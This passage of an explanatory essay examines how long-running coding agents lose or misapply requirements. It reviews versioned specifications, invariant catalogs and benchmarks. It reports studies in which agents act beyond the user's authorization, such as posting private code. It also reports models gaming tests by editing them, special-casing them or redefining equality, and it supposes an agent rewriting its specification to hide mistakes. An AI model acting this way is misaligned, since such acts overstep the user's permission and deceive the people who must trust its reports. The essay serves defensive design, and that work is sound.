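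Wink also monitors sessions as they happen and inserts a reminder when it detects a problem. The agent returned to the task 87.8 percent of the time in sessions with one reminder about specification drift, and 78.5 percent of the time in sessions with several. A language model judged recovery from the 15 steps after a reminder, so an agent that strayed again later would still count as recovered. Some agents corrected themselves before the reminder arrived.

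A separate comparison suggests a smaller benefit. Wink checked sessions every five steps and found some kind of misbehavior in 18.6 percent of checks without reminders and 15.1 percent with them, a reduction of about a fifth. This may be partly because a reminder comes only after the agent has gone wrong. That timing also makes reminders of little use for R4, since nobody can unsend 40,000 emails.

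*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta system that examines the finished code. One step uses the conversation and related documents, but not the code change, to infer what the programmer wanted. Another describes the code change without using the conversation. A model then compares the inferred intent with the description and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100.

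The system sorted 118 code changes into five categories and agreed with human raters on 64.4 percent of them. Most of its errors were off by only one category. Programmers who saw the score reduced the mismatch between versions by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. But those who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The system would also miss a violation of R4, because an email to customers doesn't appear in a code change.

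### Acting beyond the user's permission

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026) measures a related problem, how often agents do things the user has not authorized. In one case, an agent is allowed to consult a programming forum to solve a problem but instead posts the user's private code there. The researchers ran 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software. The agent went beyond its authority at least once in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and software.

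The tasks recreate situations that tempt agents to overstep, so one run in five is not an estimate for everyday work. Many of the cases also involve vague or conflicting permissions, whereas R4 is clear. But agents overstepped even without an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent when someone had planted malicious instructions. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0 percent of runs compared with 21.6 percent, though this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

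### Whether better models are removing the problem

Better models seem to lose fewer instructions. In the Wink data, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2 percent of sessions, compared with 18.7 percent for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it also made fewer unrequested changes. However, programmers may have given the two models different work. Larger context windows help too, because the software can compact less often. In the program-rebuilding tests, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens reduced GPT-5.4's compactions from about 15 per run to 2.

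The October study is less encouraging. It tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no correlation between completing tasks and staying within the user's permission. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. Remembering a rule and refraining from unauthorized actions may be separate abilities, and there is better evidence that models have improved at remembering. Stronger models have come out since, but there seem to be no published results for them on these tests.

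Developers who look only at task scores could easily miss the problem. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same no matter how often the software compacted their context, even though their summaries left out rules.

People are also likely to give better agents longer jobs. Suppose a new model halves R4's risk of being lost at each compaction, from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the owner responds by delegating a project with 40 compactions instead of 20. R4's chance of lasting to the end is then 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, the same as before.

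## Keeping the specification in versions

A versioned specification is a series of dated versions, with a record of each change, who made it and why. It is meant to keep the file an agent rereads in line with what the owner wants. Programmers already store code this way. Saving old versions is easy, but it is harder to work out what else has to change when one line does.

### The switch to annual billing in six steps

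By day 10, the agent has added three lines of its own below the owner's four, spelling out how it is building the billing system:

- R5: store twelve charges a year for each subscriber.
- R6: retry a failed card before the next month's charge.
- R7: give no refund when a subscriber cancels partway through a paid period.

Each line has one or more automated tests. When the owner decides to replace monthly billing with annual billing, the two of them proceed as follows:

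1. They fix a baseline, a dated state of the specification that the owner has approved. Version 1 contains R1 to R7 as they stand that morning, with the code and test results that go with them.
2. The owner records the change: "R1: 'monthly' becomes 'annually'. Changed by the owner on day 10. Reason: business clients want one invoice a year."
3. The agent follows the links from R1 to everything that depends on it, which engineers call impact analysis. It finds R2, R5 and R6.
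4. It marks those three requirements as in doubt, along with nine tests.
5. It redoes or reconfirms each item, and asks the owner about any that involve a choice.
6. The owner accepts version 2 once nothing is in doubt.

| Requirement | Tests in doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1, billing period | 2 | rewrite the tests |
| R2, reminder 7 days before renewal | 2 | owner reconfirms, tests stand |
| R5, twelve charges a year | 3 | redo |
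| R6, retry before the next month | 2 | redo |

An item in doubt may still be correct. R2's tests pass before and after the change, because the reminder still goes out seven days before the stored date. But seven days might not be enough for a subscriber who may not have heard from the publisher for a year. If the owner considers this and keeps the seven days, the wording of R2 stays the same, but the record now shows that the owner chose seven days with annual plans in mind.

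R7, the no-refund rule, is missing from the table. The agent decided against refunds because a single month costs so little, but it never recorded that R7 depends on R1. At €8 a month, someone who cancels early loses at most €8. With an annual plan at €96, someone who cancels after one month loses €88. R7's only test checks that a cancellation triggers no refund, so it still passes, and version 2 goes out with R7 out of date.

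Such omissions are likely even when the agent keeps good records. If each link has an independent 90 percent chance of being recorded, the chance that the links to all four of R1's dependents are recorded is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. About a third of such changes would therefore miss at least one dependent. The agent could also search for unlinked lines that assume monthly billing, though this would produce some false alarms.

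### Withdrawing a conclusion when its premise goes

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 automated much of steps 3 to 5 for programs that draw conclusions. The reasoning program hands over each conclusion with a justification, which lists the beliefs it requires and any beliefs that must be absent. The system then labels each belief "in" (currently held) or "out" by one rule:

> A belief is in if at least one of its justifications has all its required beliefs in and all its excluded beliefs out.

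A premise depends on no other belief, so it stays in until someone retracts it. In R4, the excluded belief is "the owner has approved the launch". The agent holds "send customers no email" as long as that belief is out. When the approval arrives, the belief comes in and the ban goes out without anyone having to delete it.

When "billing is monthly" goes out, the system clears the labels of everything that depended on it and then works out each label again. "Store twelve charges a year" goes out because it has no other support. The decision to let the payment company store card details stays in because security is a separate justification for it.

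Doyle's system also rejects circular support, a danger for agents that summarize their own work. For example, a summary from day 8 might mention twelve charges a year because the design does, and the agent might later consult that summary when revising the design. After R1 changes, the summary and the design would each seem to justify the other. The system drops both because neither traces back to a premise that still holds. It stores withdrawn beliefs so it can restore them if the owner goes back to monthly billing.

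The system would not catch R7, however. The agent gave no justification for it, so the system would treat it as a premise and leave it in.

A specification also needs a milder status than "out", because its links are looser than logical ones. R2 doesn't become false when billing becomes annual, so removing it outright, as StateForge does with dependent conclusions, would go too far.

### Spec Kit and Kiro

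Current tools for spec-driven development, in which an agent works from a written specification, cover parts of this procedure. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) presents Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit. The user describes what to build and why, and a coding agent writes a full specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks. According to GitHub's documentation, each phase produces a text file that is used in the next. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes a separate "constitution" file for the project's principles and non-negotiable requirements. The publisher would probably put R3 and R4 in that file.

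Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, also works from files. Its *Concepts* page lists three, one each for requirements, design and tasks. According to Kiro's *best practices* page, when a requirement changes, the user edits the requirements file, selects "Refine" to update the design and the task list, and then has Kiro create tasks for the new requirements.

For the publisher, these steps would carry "annually" from R1 into the design and produce a task to store one charge a year. But the new tasks cover only work the agent still has to do. If it finished the refund code on day 7, it won't reopen that code unless someone notices that annual charges affect refunds.

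Accounts differ on how long people keep specification files. *The Spec Growth Engine* reports that Kiro's users delete a specification once the feature is complete, and that Spec Kit in practice starts a new branch for each change. Kiro's documentation, however, says specifications are designed for continuous refinement. Both may be right, since users may delete specifications that the tool would let them keep refining. People who discard a specification after the first build can't use it to detect a change on day 10.

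### A specification that can block the code

*The Spec Growth Engine*, first released in June 2026, requires code to agree with the specification before it can be accepted. It divides a system into components and gives each one a specification file that lists what the component is supposed to do, which other components it uses and which code belongs to it. A program compares these declarations with the code, mainly by checking which files import which others. For example, if the billing code starts using the newsletter component without a declared dependency, the program rejects the change until someone corrects the code or the specification.

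The paper's claim that this makes drift "a structural impossibility" is too strong, because the check mostly covers how the parts connect. In this design, a promise without a test only triggers a warning, and nobody can tell from a list of imports that a refund rule no longer suits annual plans. The paper illustrates the method with an invented online checkout and reports no experiment.

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a working system that comes close to the six steps. The engine stores an "accepted state" of every specification as the baseline. When a promise changes, the engine lists the components that rely on it and the test results recorded against the old wording. A later change voids earlier test evidence. A change that could break other components stays pending until it is accepted, usually by a person. Until then, neither the changed component nor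 those that rely on it can count as verified.

If the right links were declared, this engine would hold up R2, R5 and R6 automatically. It could also find an undeclared link if one component's code imported another's. It would still miss R7 if R7's only connection to R1 were an argument about price that the agent made but didn't write down.

The evidence for the working version is one number-guessing game, built three times. In the first build, a person directed models that wrote the specifications and code. All 43 tests passed, but a model that compared the result with the written goal found three gaps. For example, no test would have failed if the game had saved data between runs, which the goal forbids. Two revisions closed these gaps and a fourth. Two agent runs with the same goal took 15 and 32 minutes, and each left a decision for a person to make or review.

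One model played every role, so the model that did the work also reviewed it. More importantly, the goal never changed during any of the builds. The game shows that the engine works on a small project, but doesn't test whether it limits specification drift when an owner changes their mind.

### Whether a written file improves the work

Keeping a specification file up to date makes sense only if agents do better with the file than without it. Most of the evidence on this comes from instruction files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agent software loads at the start of each session. They describe how to build and test a project and what conventions to follow.

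Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files such as AGENTS.md. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, while files generated by a model lowered it by 2 percent and raised costs by 23 percent. Either difference in success rate could be due to chance. The agents did follow the instructions; for example, they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

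Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. An experiment this small would miss even a 30-point improvement about four times in ten. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the full suite 2.4 times per run with the file and 3.7 times without it, though this comparison covers only a few tasks.

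These results are a good reason not to fill a file with facts that an agent can find in the code. They are weaker evidence against a file like the publisher's. Khatri found that agents mostly failed because they lacked skill, not knowledge about the project, and both studies graded the work by running tests. Even a skilled agent can't infer from the code that it must wait for the owner's approval, and those tests would not have caught an email sent too early.

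### When a stale file is worse than none

An outdated instruction file can do more harm than a missing one. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents had to choose between a better and a worse way of writing code. They chose the better way 100 percent of the time when a written standard agreed with it, 33 percent of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse way.

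Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed.

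Xu and Wu attribute this to how the file and the code reach the model. The software delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank below instructions. This ranking protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, but it also gives an outdated line in the file priority over the code it once described.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company intends its models to behave, includes this ranking and, as Xu and Wu note, gives tool output no authority of its own. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and has released dated revisions since, so outsiders can compare versions and see which intended behavior changed. Publishing a new version doesn't retrain a model, so the document and the model's behavior can conflict for a while, as R1 and R5 do on day 10. The dates help people judge whether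 a model's odd behavior conflicts with the current version or is left over from an earlier one.

Xu and Wu's remedy was one sentence in the user's own instruction file telling agents to follow the existing code's conventions when documentation and code disagree, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and every run passed its tests. But in all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source. After the publisher's owner changes R1, the code is the outdated source, and an agent that applied the same rule to billing would go back to charging monthly. To resolve such a conflict, the agent needs to know which source changed last and whether the change was deliberate. A version history can record both.

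Some stale lines do little damage because the agent runs into an error and recovers. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real stale lines by leaving each in place, correcting it or deleting it, across 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed the assigned bug anyway, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra tool calls, a third more than with the correct command. It needed as many when the line was deleted, so deleting a stale line is not always enough.

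None of the agents repaired the file, so the next session would have the same problem. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests, although the software reported success. An outdated R1 would be even harder to notice, because a missing folder eventually causes an error, while charging people monthly wouldn't break anything in the publisher's system.

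It is unclear how many files are out of date. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of AI configuration files had never changed after their first version. *Agent READMEs* (2025), by contrast, found that developers actively maintain such files with substantial edits. Neither result measures this directly, because an unchanged file may still be correct and edits can miss outdated instructions, as with the stale test command that remained in its file through two later edits.

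Treude and Baltes checked 356 public repositories and found potentially outdated references to code in 23.0 percent of them. The check covers only identifiers, the names of things in the code, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes, so it would not detect that "monthly" was wrong.

### Agents that extend their own code

Several benchmarks give an agent a series of specifications and make it build on its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files and later has to support other languages. If its code assumes Python throughout, it faces the kind of rewrite that the publisher faces with "twelve charges a year". The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages, and no model solved a whole problem. Asking for cleaner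 code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline in quality.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes later requests that correct or contradict earlier ones. Agents passed 43.2 percent of the early rounds that only added something, 31.9 percent of those that corrected something and 25.0 percent of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. They scored 50.1 on tasks where project documents held the lasting requirements and about 21 on the others. That fits the idea that a maintained file helps, but only four of the 26 tasks used such documents, and those four may have been easier for other reasons.

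Newer models do much better on a larger test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) used 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of real projects. Each request starts a fresh conversation, and only the code carries over. Ten models completed 51 percent of chains on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7 percent.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51 percent with a 95 percent success rate on single requests, which makes the drop look worse than it is. If each request had an independent 95 percent chance of success, an agent would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time, close to the 39 percent of attempts in which nothing went wrong. A better comparison is between the agent's results on the same request when it builds on the original developers' code and when it builds on code containing its own undetected mistake. The agent failed 9 to 19 percentage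 points more often with the mistake present. When its earlier code had passed outside tests, it did almost as well as on the developers' code.

If the owner accepts version 2 as the baseline because the agent reports that everything works, later work may rest on a hidden error. Agents are also poor at rechecking finished work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether an implementation was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of the ten models accepted at least 77 percent of wrong implementations.

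Telling the models once after each failed request that verification had failed, and allowing one repair, raised completion from 51 to 59 percent. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of repeating only that something was wrong. A mark that reads "R5 in doubt because R1 is now annual" should likewise be more useful than a request to check everything.

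### Edits that fit the file to the work

An agent that can edit the specification can also make its mistakes look intended. If it fails to rebuild the tables for annual billing, it could change R5 to "store charges in twelve monthly parts", adjust the tests and report that everything passes. The code would then match the specification, but neither would match what the owner wanted.

Grabowski's engine guards against this by holding back changes to existing promises that other components rely on. But it treats a change to an acceptance criterion, the standard a component must meet to pass, as less serious. During an agent run, it accepts these changes automatically and records them for the person to read. An agent could therefore loosen a criterion before anyone looked. The separate goal file, which stays under the person's control, is the stronger protection. A reviewing model checks the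 result against that file without seeing the agent's account of its own work.

The publisher can copy this arrangement by splitting the specification. The agent may edit R5 through R7, but may only propose changes to R1 through R4. Someone other than the agent should also check the tests for those four lines. Bad edits to R5 are still possible, but the agent can't remove the standard that exposes them.

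### The cost of upkeep

Each change takes time to process. The switch to annual billing put 12 items in doubt, but only R2 needed a decision from the owner. Ten similar changes would give the agent 120 items to check and the owner perhaps ten questions to answer. At five minutes per question, the owner would spend less than an hour, far less time than it would take to rebuild ten days of work. A specification full of minor details would produce many more questions, though.

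Specifications also tend to get longer. In Grabowski's trials, the specification for a component that loads a sound file grew to a hundred lines and repeated the same prohibition five times. When a model shortened another specification from 55 lines to 50 without dropping any promised operation, the engine classed the result as a breaking change because it can't distinguish rewording from a change in meaning. The publisher's owner would do better to record only the decisions that the agent can't recover from the code.

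Cuadron and Gupta deliberately told two models that correct work was wrong. When they did this for one correct request in ten, completion fell by at most 2 percentage points. When they did it for half of the correct requests, most of the benefit of outside checking disappeared. If marks of doubt work similarly, the agent can safely mark a few items unnecessarily, but shouldn't mark the whole file whenever a line changes.

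### Changes that nobody records

The six steps begin only when someone reports a change. If the owner tells only the sales staff about annual plans, a tidy history might even make R1 look more trustworthy than it is.

Dates help a little. If R1 shows "last confirmed on day 1", the agent can see that nobody has checked it for a while. Software can also detect some changes automatically. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project guide that stores a hash, a short fingerprint of its source that changes whenever the source does. The publisher could attach a hash of the client's contract to R3, so that amending the contract would put the rule in doubt. This would not work for the owner's conversation with the sales staff, which left no document to hash.

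## Listing conditions that must hold through every change

Version histories help when a wish changes and somebody records the change. The publisher's owner also has wishes that should hold whatever else changes. For example, no customer should pay twice for the same magazines. Programmers call such a condition an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every permitted action keeps it true.

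### Proof by induction

Let s₀ be the first state of the system, and let I(s) mean that the condition holds in state s. An engineer has to show two things:

1. I(s₀) is true.
2. If I(s) is true and a permitted action turns s into s′, then I(s′) is true.

If a condition holds at the start and every permitted kind of action preserves it, the condition holds in every state those actions can reach, even after thousands of steps. The engineer therefore checks each kind of action once instead of every step.

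For R4, the ban on emailing customers before the owner approves the launch, "the number of customer emails sent without approval in force is zero" is a better invariant than "either nobody has emailed a customer, or the owner's approval is in force". The second condition is true on day 1, and writing code doesn't affect it. Sending an email keeps it true if the agent may do so only with approval. But if the owner approves the launch, the agent emails 500 subscribers, and the owner then spots a mistake and withdraws the approval, the condition becomes false although nobody broke the rule. The first condition stays true because withdrawing approval later can't change the number of emails sent without it.

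Tony Hoare's 1969 paper "An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming", which built on work by Robert Floyd, supplied rules for such proofs. In today's notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. A command preserves an invariant I when {I} C {I} is true. If the body of a loop preserves I, I still holds after any number of repetitions. The idea is attractive for agents because they also work in a loop.

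In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer brought the idea into everyday programming as "design by contract". Each operation has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the operation must deliver. A class, which bundles data with the operations on it, also has an invariant. A public operation may break the invariant partway through but must restore it before finishing. The publisher's agent could therefore hold two records for one subscriber while moving that subscriber to a new table. R4 must hold even partway through an operation, because nobody can take back an email once it is sent.

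### What an invariant can't express

In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties ("nothing bad happens") from liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Invariants express only safety. An agent assigned to build a billing system could do nothing for 30 days and still satisfy every invariant, because it would email no customers, charge nobody twice and move no records out of the EU.

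A deadline can turn some liveness properties into safety properties. R2 requires a reminder seven days before renewal, which could be written as the invariant "no charge goes through unless a reminder went out at least seven days earlier". But a system that never charges anyone also meets this condition, so the specification still needs R1.

### An entry in the catalog

In Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, the case for writing invariants down is that they identify what programmers must preserve when they modify code, yet usually remain implicit. An invariant catalog is a maintained list of them. The phrase is a description, not an established term. R4's entry might look like this:

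| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | No email goes to a customer unless the owner's approval of the launch is in force |
| Reason | Nobody can recall a mistaken message to 40,000 people |
| Who can change it | The publisher's owner |
| Check | Compare the log of outgoing mail with the customer list and the dates of approval |
| Review | Launch day |

The check is the main addition to an ordinary specification line. It forces the owner to decide what counts as a customer and where to find the evidence. A former subscriber, for example, may be on the mailing list but not in the billing database.

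### Three ways to enforce R4

The weakest protection is a sentence in the prompt, which makes a violation less likely but does not rule one out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how well such sentences work by altering programming tests so that they contradicted the written task. An agent could pass only by violating the task's specification, which counted as cheating. Every prompt included an instruction not to modify the tests.

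GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 percent of one set of short tasks when given the two loosest prompts. When the prompt also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent, but o3's fell only to 33 percent. Wording mattered less on larger, multi-file tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time with a looser prompt and 54 percent with a strict one. These models date from 2025, and the tasks left them no honest way to pass, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Still, the effect of an instruction can vary greatly with the model and the task.

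A test after each step gives a stronger guarantee. If the test can recognize a violation, the agent will not build further work on it. This works for double charges, because the publisher can refund them. For R4, a test of the mail log would only confirm that the messages had gone out.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the test. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents mostly test what a function should do, and rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. In one example, an agent's tests covered the code for handling messages in a mailbox but would also pass on a broken version that did nothing. Invariants mostly concern what should not happen or what should stay the same, so an agent's own tests are likely to be weakest at checking them.

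The strongest protection is to withhold the permission. If the agent cannot send mail to customers, R4 holds even after the compaction on day 20 drops it from the context. The publisher could give the agent a mail account that lets it test its reminders but delivers only to staff addresses until the owner lifts the restriction.

In terms of the proof, this removes an action from the permitted set, but someone has to find every action with the same effect. For instance, if the payment company emails a receipt whenever it charges a card, an agent that tested the system with one real charge would cause an email to a customer without touching the mail account. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda, proposes analyzing an agent's prompts, plans and tool descriptions before deployment. For the publisher, a useful analysis would list every tool that can cause a message to a customer.

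Software can also intercept an action just before it happens. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes commands that run at fixed points in Claude Code's work, whether or not the model would have chosen to run them. In one example, a script checks each file the agent is about to edit against a list of protected files. If the file is on the list, the script blocks the edit and sends the agent an explanation. The script covers only the agent's two editing tools, so an agent that can also run shell commands could presumably change the same file that way, unless another rule prevented it.

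### Protecting requirement lists and tests

Makers of long-running agents must also keep an agent from rewriting its own list of requirements. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a setup in which a first session expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the company's chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, each with test steps and a pass/fail field initially set to failing. Later sessions worked through the list, which kept an agent from declaring a half-finished product complete.

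This list is the counterpart of an invariant catalog, which records conditions that start out true and should stay true. The features on the list all start out failing and should eventually pass. A 30-day project probably needs both, because an agent could satisfy the catalog by doing nothing, or complete every feature while causing damage along the way.

This setup relied largely on wording and file format for protection. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends reminding the agent that "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Anthropic staff also stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models overwrote it less often than Markdown, which is closer to ordinary text. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic staff members, says the format does not prevent destructive edits.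 It is also unclear how much these measures help. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic's account gives no quantitative results.

Zhong and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of what stronger protection achieves. On one set of tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing the tests, so making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. It did less to stop GPT-5 and o3, which sometimes wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

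These are forms of specification gaming. If a check counts charges, the publisher's agent could game it by recording a second charge as an "adjustment". Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. A reasonable compromise for the publisher would be to let the agent see the conditions and most of the checks, while the owner keeps a few elsewhere, such as a comparison with the payment company's records.

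Letting agents stop and report a faulty task to a person also reduced cheating. On the larger tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

### When "billing period" changes its meaning

The hardest case for a catalog is an entry that everyone still agrees with but whose terms have changed. Suppose the catalog says on day 1:

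> No customer is charged twice in a billing period.

The agent turns this into a check that each customer has at most one charge per calendar month. On day 10 the owner switches to annual plans. If leftover monthly code keeps running with the new annual price, it will charge a subscriber €96 every month, or €1,152 over a year. The check will still pass, because there is only one charge in each month. The problem is easy to miss because the sentence needs no editing, so it looks like one of the few lines that the change did not affect.

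Replacing "month" with "year" in the check makes the condition false before the agent does anything, because existing subscribers have already paid several monthly charges this year. The first step of the induction therefore fails. Gifts can also violate the condition once the owner decides on day 25 that the giver pays. A customer who pays for her own subscription and her brother's then has two correct charges in the same year.

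What the owner cares about is closer to this:

> No two charges cover the same day of the same subscription, unless the publisher has refunded the overlap.

If each charge c pays for the days from start(c) up to but not including end(c), then any two unrefunded charges c and d for one subscription must satisfy

end(c) ≤ start(d) or end(d) ≤ start(c)

This version works for monthly plans, annual plans and gifts. It also shows a choice that the old wording obscured. If a subscriber has paid for all of March and switches to an annual plan on March 10, the publisher has to either start the new plan in April or refund the rest of March.

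Even this condition would miss the €96 monthly charges if the leftover code recorded each one as covering a single month, since the months don't overlap. Another entry, limiting each charge to €8 per month covered, could catch them because it allows €96 for a year but not for a single month. But this entry depends on the price, which will change sooner or later.

The original condition also depends on the publisher's records. Suppose the payment company takes the money but its confirmation gets lost. The records still show the subscription as unpaid, so the agent's code tries the card again. To prove that a retry can't cause a double charge, the agent needs a further condition, such as "before any retry, the records include every charge the payment company has made". Many useful invariants need a supporting condition like this, because the main condition alone isn't enough to show that the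 next action is safe.

An entry is therefore less likely to go out of date if it refers to stable things, such as days covered and subscriptions, rather than volatile ones, such as billing periods. It should also link to any definition it relies on. A link from "billing period" to R1 would have shown on day 10 that the double-charge entry might be out of date, even though its wording had not changed. The agent would then have to redo the proof, starting with the data already in the system.

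### Conditions inferred from program runs

Software can suggest conditions that nobody has written down. Daikon, built by Ernst and colleagues, runs a program, records the values of its variables and reports likely invariants, which are properties that held in every run it observed. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) lists examples such as a variable being constant, nonzero, within a range or linearly related to another variable. Daikon rediscovered the known invariants of textbook programs. It also found invariants in a C program that stated none, and these helped with changes to that program.

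A tool like this, run on the publisher's old billing records, might report that every charge is €8, that charges to the same subscriber are 28 to 31 days apart, and that the person who pays is always the person who gets the magazine. All three were true for years, but annual plans make the first two false and gifts make the third false. Ernst and colleagues (1999) acknowledged that the results depend on the quality and completeness of the test cases. More runs can remove accidental patterns, but they can't show which of the remaining patterns the owner wants to keep. The list would be most useful as a set of questions on day 10, because each property that the annual plans break might point to code that relies on it.

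### Conditions written by language models

Language models can derive conditions from what people say they want. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models turn descriptions of 164 Python exercises into postconditions. They counted a postcondition as correct if a known good solution satisfied it on every test. A postcondition that is always true would pass this check, so they also measured completeness, the share of faulty programs that a correct postcondition rejected.

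They asked GPT-4 for conditions of two kinds, either covering the function's whole behavior or only one aspect of it:

| Requested condition | Correct | Faulty programs rejected by a correct condition |
|---|---|---|
| One aspect | 77% | 52% |
| Whole behavior | 63% | 85% |

Multiplying across each row gives a rough chance that a single attempt is both correct and able to catch a given fault. That chance is 40 percent for conditions covering one aspect of the behavior and 54 percent for those covering all of it. The fuller conditions score higher, but 37 percent of them were wrong, compared with 23 percent of the simpler ones. A wrong condition can do damage in delegated work because an agent might change good code to satisfy it.

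The kind of condition also affected how many faulty programs were rejected. In a sample of 900 one-aspect conditions, 47 percent checked the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number. Conditions with this check rejected 27 percent of the faulty programs on average. Conditions that equated part of the result with a calculated value rejected 89 percent, but only 17.5 percent of the sample did this. For the publisher, "the invoice total equals the sum of its lines" would be far more useful than "the invoice total is a number".

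Postconditions generated by language models caught 64 of 525 real bugs from Java projects, or about one in eight. On 101 bugs that either these postconditions or another tool had caught, Daikon produced a condition that distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code in three cases, and two of those conditions were wrong. One required a result to be close to 1.0 or 1.5 because those were the values in the tests, but the corrected program allows many other positive values. The comparison favors the language models because the sample left out any bug that only Daikon might have caught.

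Today's models would probably do much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, still relies on the one-in-eight result and argues that the main difficulty is knowing whether a condition is right. Only the user can settle that. Experts can be wrong too. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required every element of the answer to appear in both lists but didn't require the answer to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

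Users may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. The publisher's owner could answer a question like "Anna buys a subscription for herself and one for her brother in March. Should she be charged twice?" But TiCoder would ask this only if the candidates differed in how they treated gifts, so the gap would remain if they all ignored gifts.

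Lahiri lists changes to existing software as an open problem. A formal version of "switch to annual plans" has to state what should change and fit the conditions already in force. The double-charge entry is a small example of the difficulty, because the old condition and the new plan seem compatible until someone has to define "period".

### Missing, conflicting and outdated entries

A catalog may show no violations only because it lacks the relevant condition. One way to look for gaps is to break a copy of the system on purpose, for example by charging a test customer twice or deleting an address, and see whether any check fails. This can reveal weak checks, but only for faults that somebody thinks to introduce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an audit that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and found 345 program changes that the benchmark had wrongly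 counted as passing. If a widely used benchmark had such gaps, a catalog that one owner wrote in an afternoon can be expected to have some too.

Entries can also be compatible with one another and still prevent the agent from doing its job. Suppose the owner wants to try the new system on 50 subscribers on day 22, before approving the launch. The invariant form of R2 forbids charging them without a reminder, and R4 forbids sending the reminder. The agent can satisfy both by charging nobody, but then it can't run the trial. Checking the entries only against one another would miss this, so someone has to check whether the agent can still do the job while following all of them.

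Agents often receive instructions that contradict one another. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" in a single request to Claude Code. The model can generally work out what the user wants, but it has to think more to do so. That may be acceptable for code comments, but the owner should decide which of R2 and R4 takes priority.

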